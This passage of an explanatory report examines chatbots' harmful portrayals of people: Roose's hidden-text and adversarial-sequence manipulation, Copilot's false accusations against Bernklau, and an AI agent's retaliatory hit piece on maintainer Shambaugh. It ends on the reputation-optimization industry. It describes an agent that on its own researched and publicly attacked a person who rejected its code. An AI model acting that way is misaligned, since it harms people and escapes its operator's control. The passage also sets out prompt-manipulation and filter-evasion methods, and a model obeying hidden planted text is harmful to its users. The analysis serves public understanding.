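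Bjarnason quoted the column's example of a reformed answer, which begins "I love Kevin Roose!" and calls him one of the best technology journalists. This answer probably came from the sequence, though none of these accounts states that outright or names the chatbot. Kumar and Lakkaraju's method makes a chosen opening more likely, and "I love Kevin Roose!" is the obvious choice when the original answer ended with "I hate Kevin Roose." The model would then have continued from that opening with more praise, just as Llama-2 went on to call a $199 coffee machine inexpensive. Llama 3 is the most likely candidate, because Meta published its weights and it had produced the original insult.

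If the researchers typed the sequence into the prompt, it affected only that conversation. To change other people's conversations, the sequence would have to be on a page that their chatbots fetched, and remain intact when software extracted the page's text. It would then have to work on whichever model read it, alongside other pages and in response to a question that the researchers had not chosen. This would be difficult, since Kumar and Lakkaraju's first sequences often had no effect when only the order of the products changed.

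The coded instructions that The Decoder mentioned suggest that Roose put a sequence on his website, but no report describes a chatbot changing its answer because of it. The sequence worked in the prompt, which shows that Roose's advisers could get a model to praise him on demand, but improving what chatbots tell strangers about him is much harder.

### A trial without a control

Roose had no comparison showing what chatbots would have said if he had done nothing, and chance or an update could have changed their answers. He also knew what result he wanted, which could have affected how he worded his questions and which answers he considered significant.

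People tend to act on a problem when it is at its worst, and Roose's column followed soon after a remarkably hostile answer, so the next few answers would probably have been milder even without any hidden text. Praise from chatbots was not unusual either. Six months earlier, Roose had complained that the leading ones were obsequious.

He also changed several things at about the same time. If the white text made a difference, it is impossible to say how much was due to the order to portray him favorably and how much to the favorable information itself. The distinction matters because a chatbot that obeys hidden orders has a security problem, while one that repeats facts from a person's own website is doing what a human researcher might do, although a careful one would check them.

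Any effect almost certainly came from what the chatbots read while answering, because Roose saw the change within days and developers need months to train and release a model. He did not report comparing answers with search on and off, or finding the praise in a model that could not have read his website. Some summaries of the column suggest that the models themselves were changed. Harrison Dupré described the sequences as a way to manipulate training data, although she also reported that researchers entered them as prompts. Bhargava wrote that one expert had inserted a secret piece of code into the AI. Neither the sequence nor the white text changes a model's weights unless a developer later trains on it.

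Roose could have run a much better trial by asking each chatbot the same questions every day for a few weeks, with the hidden text on his website, then without it, then with it again. If the praise had come and gone with the text, coincidence would have been an unlikely explanation. He could also have asked about another columnist on the same days, to detect changes that the companies made to their chatbots, and checked the pages each answer cited to see whether the chatbot had visited his website. To detect a fall in disparaging answers from 20% to 10%, he would have needed about 200 answers from each chatbot with the text and another 200 without it. One person is unlikely to type that many questions, but Profound's software could have collected the answers.

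Even if Roose got chatbots to describe him more favorably, that would not show where their hostility came from. A page that a chatbot reads while answering can outweigh what the model learned in training, so new text on Roose's website could improve his description whether the hostility came from the model's weights, from search or from the wording of the question. The strategic text sequence is even less informative, because the software searches for tokens that produce the desired opening, regardless of why the model would otherwise write something else.

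Roose concluded that chatbots should not be so easy to manipulate, and asked why anyone would trust them with important tasks if a paragraph of white text could change their answers. Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told him that models hallucinate, are open to manipulation and are hard to trust. Simple Model's *Is AI Too Gullible to Trust?* also warned that political parties could use the same tricks. The trial is a weak basis for such a broad conclusion. Its tracer shows a real flaw, since at least one chatbot read text that no visitor could see, but the same chatbot rejected the one hidden claim that anyone could check.

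### Hidden text in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Roose's or Riedl's trial on a chatbot from 2025 or 2026, so it is not known whether white text on a personal website would still improve a chatbot's description of the site's owner. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, had already foreseen such attempts and compared fighting them to Google's long cat-and-mouse game with people who manipulate its rankings. The Decoder wrote after Roose's column that no reliable defense existed.

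Hidden white text is probably the easiest case to defend against. A search tool can display a page as a browser would and discard any words a visitor could not see. This would not filter out praise in a visible paragraph that few people read, and a company may decide not to use the extra computing time on every page.

Strategic text sequences are also easy to spot in their original form because they are gibberish. A filter can detect them by their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that the model gives each token. If each token in an ordinary sentence has a probability of about 5%, the sentence's perplexity is 20. If each token in a gibberish string has a probability of 0.01%, the string's perplexity is 10,000, and the filter can remove it.

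Attackers can get past such filters by making the text read naturally, as in earlier work that Kumar and Lakkaraju cited. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) studies almost the same problem as theirs, in which an attacker adds text to one product's description and a language model ranks that product against others. But it also requires the added text to be natural and hard to flag, which Kumar and Lakkaraju did not. Natural wording would help a person trying to improve their reputation even more than it helps a seller, since a flattering sentence on a personal website is hardly suspicious.

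The most recent evidence is from October 2026, when Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* reported that a researcher had invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. ChatGPT had rejected the claim about moon orphanages two years earlier, but a new deodorant is much easier to believe. The case supports The Decoder's guess that a plausible falsehood would have fooled the chatbot, but it does not show that invisible text could have done so.

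Marketplace also pointed readers to *Someone Hid It!*, a study for the International Conference on Machine Learning about attacks on the step in which a system chooses what to read. The attacks are "query-agnostic" and "black-box", so the attacker does not need to know the user's question or have access to the model's weights. Kumar and Lakkaraju assumed that the system would fetch the target's page. An attacker who could ensure this would remove one of the main obstacles to changing strangers' conversations.

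Anyone repeating the trial would have to invent a detail that has never been published, and keep it secret until the chatbots had answered. The profile of Riedl (2025) on the social network Bluesky openly lists "Time travel expert" among his interests and jobs, so a chatbot that calls him one today may never have seen any white text. News articles have also printed the claim about Roose's orphanages on the moon.

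## Martin Bernklau, a court reporter described as the criminal

In August 2024, the German public broadcaster SWR reported that Microsoft's Copilot had described the court reporter Martin Bernklau as a child abuser. Bernklau had covered criminal trials around Tübingen for decades, and Copilot attributed the defendants' crimes to him. The trials had nothing to do with chatbots, so his case shows that a chatbot can disparage a journalist for reasons unrelated to coverage of earlier chatbots.

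### What Copilot answered

Bernklau typed his name and location into Copilot to see how it would treat the articles on his culture blog. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, which retells SWR's report, Copilot described a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau from the Tübingen and Calw area who was accused of abusing children and wards. It said he had "confessed in court, was ashamed and remorseful". It also described him as an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and an undertaker who preyed on grieving women. Copilot said it was unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past had a family, then gave Bernklau's full address and phone number and, on request, directions to his home.

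The AI Incident Database's *Martin Bernklau* page dates the incident to 16 August, but the first false answer was probably earlier. Bernklau said in The Register's *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (2024) that the answers had been changing daily, even hourly, for three months.

None of the reports identifies a page that Copilot cited for the accusations, and later tests suggest that citations would not have explained much. When The Decoder asked Copilot about Bernklau for *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, it summarized SWR's report accurately. But only the fourth video it linked was Bernklau's, and the others included videos of the Nuremberg trials and of the footballer Per Mertesacker singing the national anthem. The Register's reporter asked Copilot about himself and got a passable summary with sources. When he then asked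 about his articles, Copilot listed made-up headlines on subjects he had covered. The same query later returned real articles.

### How a byline becomes a biography

Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, explained the error in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). Bernklau's name had appeared for years beside words about abuse, violence and fraud, and the model had learned to associate him with those words.

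This explains where the crimes came from, but not why the chatbot attributed them to the reporter. The form of court reports probably contributed. German newspapers usually withhold a defendant's full name and identify the person by age, district and perhaps occupation, so the reporter's name may be the only full name on the page. To answer "Who is Martin Bernklau?", a chatbot has to match a description to the name, and the only detailed description on such a page is of the defendant. Human readers know that the name under a headline is the writer's, but a language model has to infer this from the text. The answer Bernklau received seems to attach a defendant's age and confession to the reporter's name.

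A local reporter is especially exposed to this error because he writes far more than others write about him. If the web held 2,000 of his court reports and 20 pages about his life, about 99% of the pages bearing his name would describe other people. Roose is much better protected because interviews, reviews and profiles describe him as a journalist.

Thorne presumed that Bernklau's articles were in the training data. But Copilot also searches the web, and an experiment by Bernklau suggests that the same confusion can arise when the model reads search results. He entered the name and town of a judge he knew who hears criminal cases. Copilot named the judge as the perpetrator in a sexual abuse case. The judge had decided that case a few weeks earlier, and the person convicted was a psychotherapist. The case was too recent for the model's training text, so Copilot must have found it through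 search. Bernklau also said that Copilot had found a play about the serial killer Fritz Haarmann on his culture blog and named Bernklau as the play's author.

An Australian case suggests that the error can also come from a model's weights. Brian Hood helped expose a bribery scandal linked to Australia's national reserve bank. In the spring of 2023, ChatGPT described him as having pleaded guilty to the bribery and gone to prison (Sands 2023, Washington Post). Most people were then using ChatGPT without web search, so the model had probably learned to associate Hood's name with the scandal without retaining his role in it.

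Researchers could test the mechanism with a small experiment. They could write a few dozen court reports with invented bylines and unnamed defendants, give each one to a chatbot, ask who the reporter is and count how often the answer describes the defendant. Repeating this with the defendants' names included would show whether leaving them out causes the confusion. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

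### How the case differs from Roose's

Both men's names became associated with what they had covered. But if a chatbot had made Copilot's mistake with Roose, it would have described him as Sydney, perhaps as a man who declared his love to a stranger and told the stranger to leave his wife. The Llama 3 reply instead expressed hatred of Roose in the first person. Confusing a reporter with his subject does not explain that reply, and the likeliest of the rival explanations is still that the model was writing as a character.

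Copilot's answer also contained no grudge. Once it had described Bernklau as a convicted child abuser, its remark about his family, which sounds like a moral judgment, followed naturally because people make that sort of comment about such offenders. The answer was nevertheless far more damaging than anything a chatbot is known to have written about Roose. It gave an age, a district and a confession in a calm paragraph that reads like a newspaper report, while an employer or neighbor would dismiss "I hate Kevin Roose" as a malfunction.

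The difference also matters legally, because a defamation claim is usually based on a false statement of fact, such as a claim that someone has a conviction for child abuse. Roose would have had little to sue over, since a declaration of hatred makes no factual claim about him.

### What happened when Bernklau complained

Bernklau filed a criminal complaint. The Tübingen public prosecutor's office declined to press charges because no real person had written the accusations. Bernklau told The Register that prosecutors had rejected the case twice. His lawyer sent Microsoft a cease-and-desist letter. The Decoder noted that Microsoft's terms of service disclaim liability for Copilot's answers.

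The Bavarian data-protection authority got a quicker result. Bernklau said that Microsoft promised the authority it would delete the false content, but that the deletion lasted only three days. There may have been no stored record to delete, since the newspaper articles were accurate and the model generated the false statement anew each time it wrote an answer. Microsoft could have hidden certain pages from Copilot's search or filtered certain answers, but either measure could fail when the search results or the wording changed.

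Microsoft told The Register that it had investigated and taken "appropriate and immediate action". It added that Copilot tells users they are dealing with an AI system and advises them to check its links. By then Bernklau thought the company had blocked his name altogether. On 22 September, however, a user in the United States got a reply saying that Copilot had made false accusations against Bernklau and that he was innocent. Nieman Lab says Microsoft had engineered this as an automatic response. Copilot may instead have drawn on news coverage, because Perplexity, a search engine that Microsoft does not run, had also answered from SWR's report when The Decoder tried it.

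If so, publicity helped Bernklau more than the authorities had. He had long hesitated to go public because he feared it would spread the slander and make him recognizable. But SWR's report gave chatbots a page about him that said plainly that the accusations were false. The improvement depends on the chatbot's search finding that page, which also permanently places his name beside the words "child molester". A model prone to this kind of mistake could one day repeat the accusation without the word "falsely".

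The latest coverage is *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026), a video report that the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle published on 4 May 2026. It describes Bernklau as retired and says that his attempt at legal action initially failed.

### Other complaints and lawsuits

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets people demand that an organization correct false information about them. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group Noyb relied on this right in asking Austria's data-protection authority to investigate OpenAI and make it ensure that its models give accurate information about people. According to heise online, OpenAI maintained that it could filter or block data about a person who complained, but that this would affect all information about the person, not only the error.

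Government Technology's *Did AI falsely accuse a man in Norway of a crime?* recounts a later case that was worse than Bernklau's. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it accused him of killing two of his children. Noyb took his case to Norway's data-protection authority in March 2025. Holmen was not a public figure or a crime reporter, so ChatGPT probably invented the crime instead of taking it from stories that carried his name.

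Hood planned to sue OpenAI for defamation, in what could have been the first such case, but did not go through with it. In the United States, the radio host Mark Walters sued after a journalist asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit that did not involve him, and it answered that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia judge let the case proceed in January 2024, but the court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer. That reasoning would help a company whenever the only person who sees a false answer knows it is false, as when people ask a chatbot about themselves.

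A German court was more receptive in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates and shows with its search results. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that an overview had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams under changing names. On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I held Google directly liable and granted an interim injunction. The court's *Final Judgment* (2026) threatens a fine or imprisonment for each violation. The fines can reach €250,000, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). The same article reports the court's reasoning that Google's software words the overviews itself, that the overviews contained claims found in none of the sources, and that treating them as ordinary search results would leave victims without a remedy.

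The Tübingen prosecutors had looked for a human author and found none. The Munich court treated the company that operates the software as the maker of the statement, which it could do because a civil injunction does not require anyone to have committed a crime. The court's first two reasons seem to apply equally to Copilot's answers about Bernklau. But other courts do not have to follow a regional court's interim ruling. Google told Ars Technica that the decision was not yet final, and the trade magazine Security Management reported that Google would appeal.

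### What the remedies change

Almost every available remedy works on what the chatbot reads or displays and leaves the model's weights as they were.

| Remedy | What it changes | Does it change the weights? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for deletion under the GDPR | Search results or filters, at the company's choice | Not normally | The false answer can return, as Bernklau's did |
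| Injunction | Which statements the company may repeat | Only if the company retrains the model | Covers one company and particular claims |
| Damages | Compensation for past harm | No | The victim may have to prove fault and harm |
| Accurate page about the person | What a chatbot with search reads | No | Does nothing when search is off |
| Block on the name | Whether any answer appears | No | Removes true information too |
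| Removing the byline from training text | What the next model learns | Yes, after new training | Separates the reporter from his own work |

Thorne proposed cleaning the training data as the only permanent fix for Bernklau, but he considered it impractical to do this for an entire training collection. It might not be permanent either, because a chatbot could still find Bernklau's articles through search. A better fix would be to train models to distinguish an article's author from its subjects, or to have the search software label the author's name before passing a page to the model. Many websites already store the author in a separate field that software can read. Either fix would help judges and lawyers as well as reporters, without anyone having to complain first.

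### Blocks on names

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write certain names. The best known was "David Mayer". Others included Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to sexual harassment. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT began to write it again. The answers stopped partway through, so separate software was evidently checking the model's output for those names. The model could still have produced the old accusations.

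A block reliably stops one product from repeating a libel, and for someone described as a child abuser that may be worth almost any inconvenience, but the inconvenience to a working journalist is considerable. A source deciding whether to trust a reporter cannot use the chatbot to look up her record, and an editor cannot use it to find out what she has published. If the software checks every answer for the name, a request to summarize one of her articles may fail as soon as the summary credits her. Bernklau had gone to Copilot to see how it presented his blog, and a complete block would stop it from presenting the blog at all.

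Blocking a name also affects people who share it but never complained. A filter that looks for an exact spelling may miss a misspelled name, so the accusation can still appear. Anyone who wanted to stop ChatGPT from summarizing a web page could have tried adding a blocked name to it, in white text if they wanted to hide it from readers.

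## Scott Shambaugh, attacked in a post written by an AI agent

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer in Denver, on its own website, where any reader or search engine could find it. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands and posting text, without a person approving each step. Shambaugh is not a journalist, but he had publicly turned down the agent's work, and he then reported how it responded. In the earlier cases, Roose and Bernklau found out what chatbots wrote about them because someone had asked, and Bing Chat's insults reached the web only when people copied them there.

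### The closed contribution

Shambaugh told the story in four blog posts that share the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python graphing library with about 130 million downloads a month. He explained that AI tools had produced so many poor contributions that the project required every new change to involve a person who understood the code.

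Around 11 February, an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib on GitHub, where its developers keep and discuss their code. The change replaced a slow operation in three places. Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a post on the agent's website, reports a 36% time saving. Willison (2026) thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated, and noticed that the account's profile had the crab and lobster emoji associated with OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer.

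Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was meant for human contributors. The project sets aside easy tasks like this one so that beginners can learn from them. Shambaugh had found the speedup himself, and he wrote that describing it had taken him longer than making the change would have.

By its own account, the agent then searched Shambaugh's GitHub record, in a step it labeled "Research the target". It found at least seven speed improvements he had contributed himself. It wrote a post about him, published it and linked to it under the closed proposal, all within about two hours. It listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons it wrote down afterwards.

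### What the post claimed

The agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice against AI in a post of about 1,100 words. It claimed that its code had threatened him and made him doubt his own value, and that he was protecting "his little fiefdom". It called him a hypocrite because the project had accepted a 25% speedup from him, but he refused the agent's 36% speedup. It also used personal information from elsewhere on the web to argue that he was better than this.

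Shambaugh wrote that the post presented hallucinated details as truth, but he did not list them, so it is unclear which factual claims the agent invented. The post's central claim, that he closed the proposal because an AI had submitted it, was accurate. The agent was guessing at his motives, since a record of code contributions cannot show that someone is insecure. It also left out why the project had reserved the task for people. The agent claimed that nothing was wrong with the code, but the maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having.

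Shambaugh called the post defamatory on his blog, but his view later softened. In an interview on 9 March with Weiss (2026), for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he did not consider it libelous. He said the untrue parts were "not materially defaming" and that some of the damaging parts were true but would be shameful only if he had rejected a person. The post is therefore harder to refute than Copilot's claims about Bernklau, which can be checked against court records, because no record can settle whether refusing an AI's code is prejudice.

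The agent later apologized in the GitHub discussion and in another post. It left the original post online and kept submitting code to other projects.

### How far a person directed it

About six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies. Shambaugh, who published the operator's statement, does not name the model that wrote the post.

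The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". In the statement, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. One line reads "I did tell it what to say", but it comes between two denials, so the operator probably left out the word "not". After the agent reported the criticism, the operator told it to act more professionally, which may be why it apologized.

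The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, a file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality and works much like a system prompt. It included the line "Your a scientific programming God!" and instructed the model to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not let humans or AI intimidate it, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared. Shambaugh told Weiss that the post was consistent with this role, since people with that outlook lash out online in much the same way. The most likely explanation of Llama 3's reply about Roose is similar, and neither explanation requires a model to resent anyone.

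Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a person posing as one. His main evidence is the account's GitHub activity, which continued at regular intervals for 59 hours. He found that the post went up eight hours into that stretch.

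The account was active for 59 hours without a break, so software was almost certainly running it. But the operator could still have ordered the post in a brief private message, which the GitHub log would not show. The operator and the agent published matching copies of SOUL.md, but this is weak confirmation because the operator could post on the agent's website. Shambaugh also noted that the operator makes spelling mistakes, while the agent's prose is polished. That suggests an AI wrote the post, but the operator may have asked for it.

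Several readers doubted that the agent had acted alone. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, thought a person had most likely used AI to write the code, felt insecure when Shambaugh rejected it, and told an AI to write the attack. Under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), Daniel Feenberg commented that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt, and that AI can no more take responsibility than a typewriter can. A reader of Shambaugh's blog thought the post's tone differed too much from the agent's other writing and suspected that someone was role-playing through the agent. Gizmodo's *It's probably a bit much to say this AI agent cyberbullied* found the news coverage too credulous, and the title of the entry in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) includes the word "allegedly".

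There is strong evidence that an AI wrote the post, but much weaker evidence that nobody told it to. That claim depends heavily on the word of the agent's anonymous operator, who has a reason to deny ordering the attack. Even by the operator's account, they gave the agent a combative character and told it to respond without asking first. Shambaugh thought that whether the operator ordered the attack mattered little to the public, because personal attacks had become easy to produce either way. It matters more for judging AI hostility. If the operator did order it, this is an ordinary case of a person using a chatbot to insult someone.

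### The invented quotations

On Friday 13 February, Ars Technica published an article about the affair with several quotations attributed to Shambaugh. He had not spoken to the site, and the quotations were not in his blog post. In one, he supposedly warned that false AI-written claims could become "part of a persistent public record". Shambaugh's blog blocks AI tools from collecting its text, and he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotations.

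Ars Technica withdrew the article. A staff member announced the removal that Friday afternoon, according to a notice copied by a reader of Shambaugh's blog, but TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal two days later. On 15 February, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher published a note acknowledging "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool", as 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported. The OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) names ChatGPT and an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but at least part of that page is AI-generated.

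Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed that Ars Technica had fired Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter and a co-author of the article. Edwards had apologized and taken responsibility. In 2023, Bing Chat falsely accused him of doctoring screenshots. A chatbot that looks him up today could find both that accusation and accurate reports about the invented quotations, and might combine them into a claim that he fabricated evidence about Bing.

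### From the post to a hiring decision

In his first post, Shambaugh imagined a hiring department asking ChatGPT to review his application. He wondered whether the chatbot would find the agent's post, "sympathize with a fellow AI" and report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. For the post to hurt his application this way, a search engine has to list it, the chatbot has to fetch it, the model has to treat its claims as true, and the employer has to act on the answer.

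Shambaugh said in WTOP's *Are you ready for AI to defame you online* (2026) that a day after the attack, the post was on the first page of Google results for his name. Nobody else seems to have recorded its rank, but the claim is credible because most people's names have few competing search results. The post stayed up, and Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account because he wanted a public record of what had happened.

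Chatbots may also have fetched the agent's pages. Shambaugh asked several to research the affair, and their safety filters often ended the conversation at once. He did not name the chatbots or publish their replies. Two of his readers suggested that visitors had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string of characters that makes Anthropic's Claude refuse to continue. If they were right, Claude had read those pages and stopped because of the string, not because of the subject. Nobody appears to have published a test of what chatbots now say about Shambaugh.

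Tests with other names show that chatbots can repeat claims from such a page. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website falsely claiming that he was a hot-dog-eating champion. Within a day, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Claude was not.

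Reboot Online's *Negative GEO experiment* is closer to Shambaugh's situation. The marketing agency published damaging claims about an invented man called Fred and questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and other models several times a day. After several weeks, a few of them cited the pages and repeated some of the claims. A false boast therefore seems to spread more easily than an accusation, though the two tests differed too much for a firm comparison.

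Models can resist false claims when other sources contradict them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that they did surprisingly well with questions built on false stories, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. But journalists and fact-checkers had covered those stories, and fact-checkers seldom check claims about a volunteer programmer.

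Nobody has observed a chatbot accepting the agent's case against Shambaugh, but some people did. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post instead of to his account of the incident or the GitHub discussion. A chatbot that read only the agent's post could be misled in the same way, even if it had no sympathy for a fellow AI. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI tools, which makes this more likely, because a chatbot may still be able to open the agent's blog.

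There is no evidence that a chatbot would favor the agent that attacked Shambaugh because both are AI. A self-described OpenClaw agent commented under Shambaugh's first two posts and took his side in the second comment. A person had posted that comment, so it is weak evidence of what an agent would do unprompted. A better test would show a chatbot the same attack many times under an AI's name and many times under a human programmer's, then compare how often it agreed with it.

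There is also no observed case of an employer rejecting an applicant over such a post. Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* (2026) reports that AI recruitment tools already search the web for information about candidates, but it names no tool and no rejected applicant. Shambaugh is probably safer than he was on the first day, because a search for his name should now find many stories that blame the agent. He had the time and knowledge to spend hours that day writing a reply, and he expects most future targets to be less prepared.

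Companies may also collect the post as training text, though nobody has shown that any did. The experiments with planted text suggest that one page is unlikely to make a model hostile to Shambaugh, and the training text would contain far more news coverage of the attack. A model trained on that coverage would mostly learn that an agent called MJ Rathbun attacked a programmer who had rejected its code. It could then write as Rathbun if someone asked how it felt about Shambaugh, much as Llama 3 seems to have written as Sydney.

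There is no count of similar attacks. Matias (2026) cited the case on the social network Mastodon, expected both deliberate and unintentional harassment by agents to become more common, and asked whether anyone was collecting examples. Victims may have more trouble than Bernklau did finding someone to hold responsible. Bernklau could at least complain to Microsoft, but the agent that attacked Shambaugh was free software that an unknown person ran with several companies' models. Shambaugh told Weiss that identifying the operator would require subpoenaing GitHub for an email address and then subpoenaing the email provider.

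## The business of managing reputations with AI models

Shambaugh defended his name by writing his own account of the affair, which search engines and chatbots could then find. Companies pay for much the same work, sold as generative engine optimization (GEO) or answer engine optimization (AEO), to make AI systems mention them more often or more favorably. It grew out of search engine optimization, which moves a client's web pages up Google's rankings.

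In 2024, when Roose consulted the startup Profound, Harrison Dupré called the business of managing reputations with AI models a cottage industry. Investors valued Profound alone at $1.8 billion in September 2026.

### Profound and its customers

James Cadwallader and Dylan Babbs founded Profound in New York in 2024. The company sells software to marketing departments and has raised money five times in just over two years. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, covers the first three rounds in its profile *Profound*, and press reports cover the other two.

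| Date | Amount | Main investors | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $3.5 million | South Park Commons | $3.5 million |
| June 2025 | $20 million | Kleiner Perkins | $23.5 million |
| August 2025 | $35 million | Sequoia Capital | $58.5 million |
| February 2026 | $96 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | about $155 million |
| September 2026 | $180 million | Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins | about $335 million |

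Profound's February funding round valued the company at $1 billion (Lazarus, 2026, *As AI threatens search, Profound raises $96 million*). Seven months later, its valuation had risen to $1.8 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Profound raised $180m at a $1.8bn valuation to sell brands visibility*).

In February Profound had more than 700 corporate customers, including a tenth of the Fortune 500. Among them were Target, Walmart, U.S. Bank and the design software company Figma. By September it claimed more than 1,000 corporate clients and said that its revenue had tripled in six months, according to Inc. Russia. Profound is private and does not have to publish accounts, so these figures come from the company itself, and the tripling means little without a starting figure. Lazarus gives neither revenue nor prices. At $1.8 billion, the company is priced at roughly $1.8 million per client, which makes sense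 only if investors expect many more clients or very large contracts.

Profound has competitors of every size. Goldman (2025), in *Profound raises $35M as Sequoia backs its ambitious bid*, described startups competing to help brands stay visible in chatbots' answers, and investors are still funding new ones. *The Prompting Company* (2026), on the public relations trade site Everything-PR, covers a firm that raised $6.5 million in a first round led by Peak XV Partners.

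All the customers Profound names are companies. Harrison Dupré's 2024 article listed people among the industry's clients, along with brands and websites, but its only example was Roose, who was writing a column about the subject. An individual also needs less than a company does, because a person mostly has to worry about a handful of questions that contain their name, while Walmart has to worry about thousands that might bring up its name. Asking ten questions 20 times each on five chatbots would produce 1,000 answers, which a programmer could collect in an afternoon.

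### What a client buys

A chatbot's answer has no rank to look up, so the vendor has to ask the chatbot and record what comes back. Profound does this on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot, Claude and Google's AI products, among others. The work runs in a loop:

1. The vendor chooses questions that customers might ask and submits each one to several chatbots many times.
2. Software counts the answers that mention the client, rates the tone of each mention, and does the same for competitors.
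3. The software lists the web pages that the answers cite, to find out where a claim may have come from.
4. The vendor or the client writes new pages, edits old ones, or asks the owners of the cited pages to change them.
5. The vendor asks the questions again and compares the scores.

Suppose Tarn Audio, a fictional maker of hearing aids, hires such a vendor. The vendor collects 100 answers to "Which hearing aids are best for phone calls?" Tarn appears in 34 of them and its main rival in 61. Nine of the 34 mention a product recall, and eight of those nine cite the same forum thread. Tarn publishes a page about its current models and persuades the forum's moderators to add a note about those models. A month later, Tarn appears in 41 of 100 answers.

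A vendor could report a rise in score from 34% to 41% as a 20% improvement, but the difference may be due to chance. With 100 answers in each round, the 7-point difference is uncertain by about 13 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, the vendor would need about 750 answers in each round. Buyers should therefore ask how many answers each score is based on.

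Profound also sells the writing in step 4. In February 2026 it launched Profound Agents, programs that draft marketing text, watch for changes in chatbots' answers and handle some public relations work. Profound (2026) claimed that more than 500 customers used them daily. The company said in its announcement that marketers needed "the ability to influence" what AI systems say about a brand as well as to see it.

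### The paper that named the trade

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues introduced the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO* (2023). They used "generative engine" for any system that fetches web pages and has a language model write an answer from them, with citations. They asked whether the owner of a fetched page could edit it so that it took up more of the answer.

They first had to define how much of an answer belongs to a page. Their main measure adds up the words in every sentence that cites the page and gives earlier sentences more weight, because readers are more likely to see them:

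Score(page) = Σ words(s) × e^(−position(s)/n), divided by the total words in the answer

The sum runs over the sentences s that cite the page, and n is the number of sentences in the answer. Pages cited in the same sentence split its words equally. The researchers then rescaled the scores to total 100% for each answer. In an answer with four equally long sentences, each citing a different page, the page cited first would get 35% and the page cited last 17%.

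The benchmark, GEO-bench, contains 10,000 queries. Some are real searches from Bing and Google, and others are debate questions, Oxford essay questions and queries that GPT-4 wrote. Each comes with the text of the top five Google results. Aggarwal and colleagues tested their edits on 1,000 of the queries. For each query, they picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways. They then gave all five pages to GPT-3.5 and collected five answers to reduce the effect of chance.

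| Edit to the page | Page's share of the answer | Change from the unedited page |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | |
| Repeat keywords from the query | 17.7% | −8% |
| Add unusual words | 20.5% | +6% |
| Adopt a more authoritative tone | 21.3% | +10% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0% | +14% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7% | +18% |
| Cite sources | 24.6% | +27% |
| Improve the fluency | 24.7% | +28% |
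| Add statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| Add quotations | 27.2% | +41% |

Repeating keywords, a standard search engine optimization trick, made things worse. Adding quotations worked best overall and helped most with questions about people and society, explanations and history, which is encouraging for someone who wants to improve a personal reputation. On Perplexity, a commercial search engine, adding quotations raised the average share from 24.1% to 29.1%.

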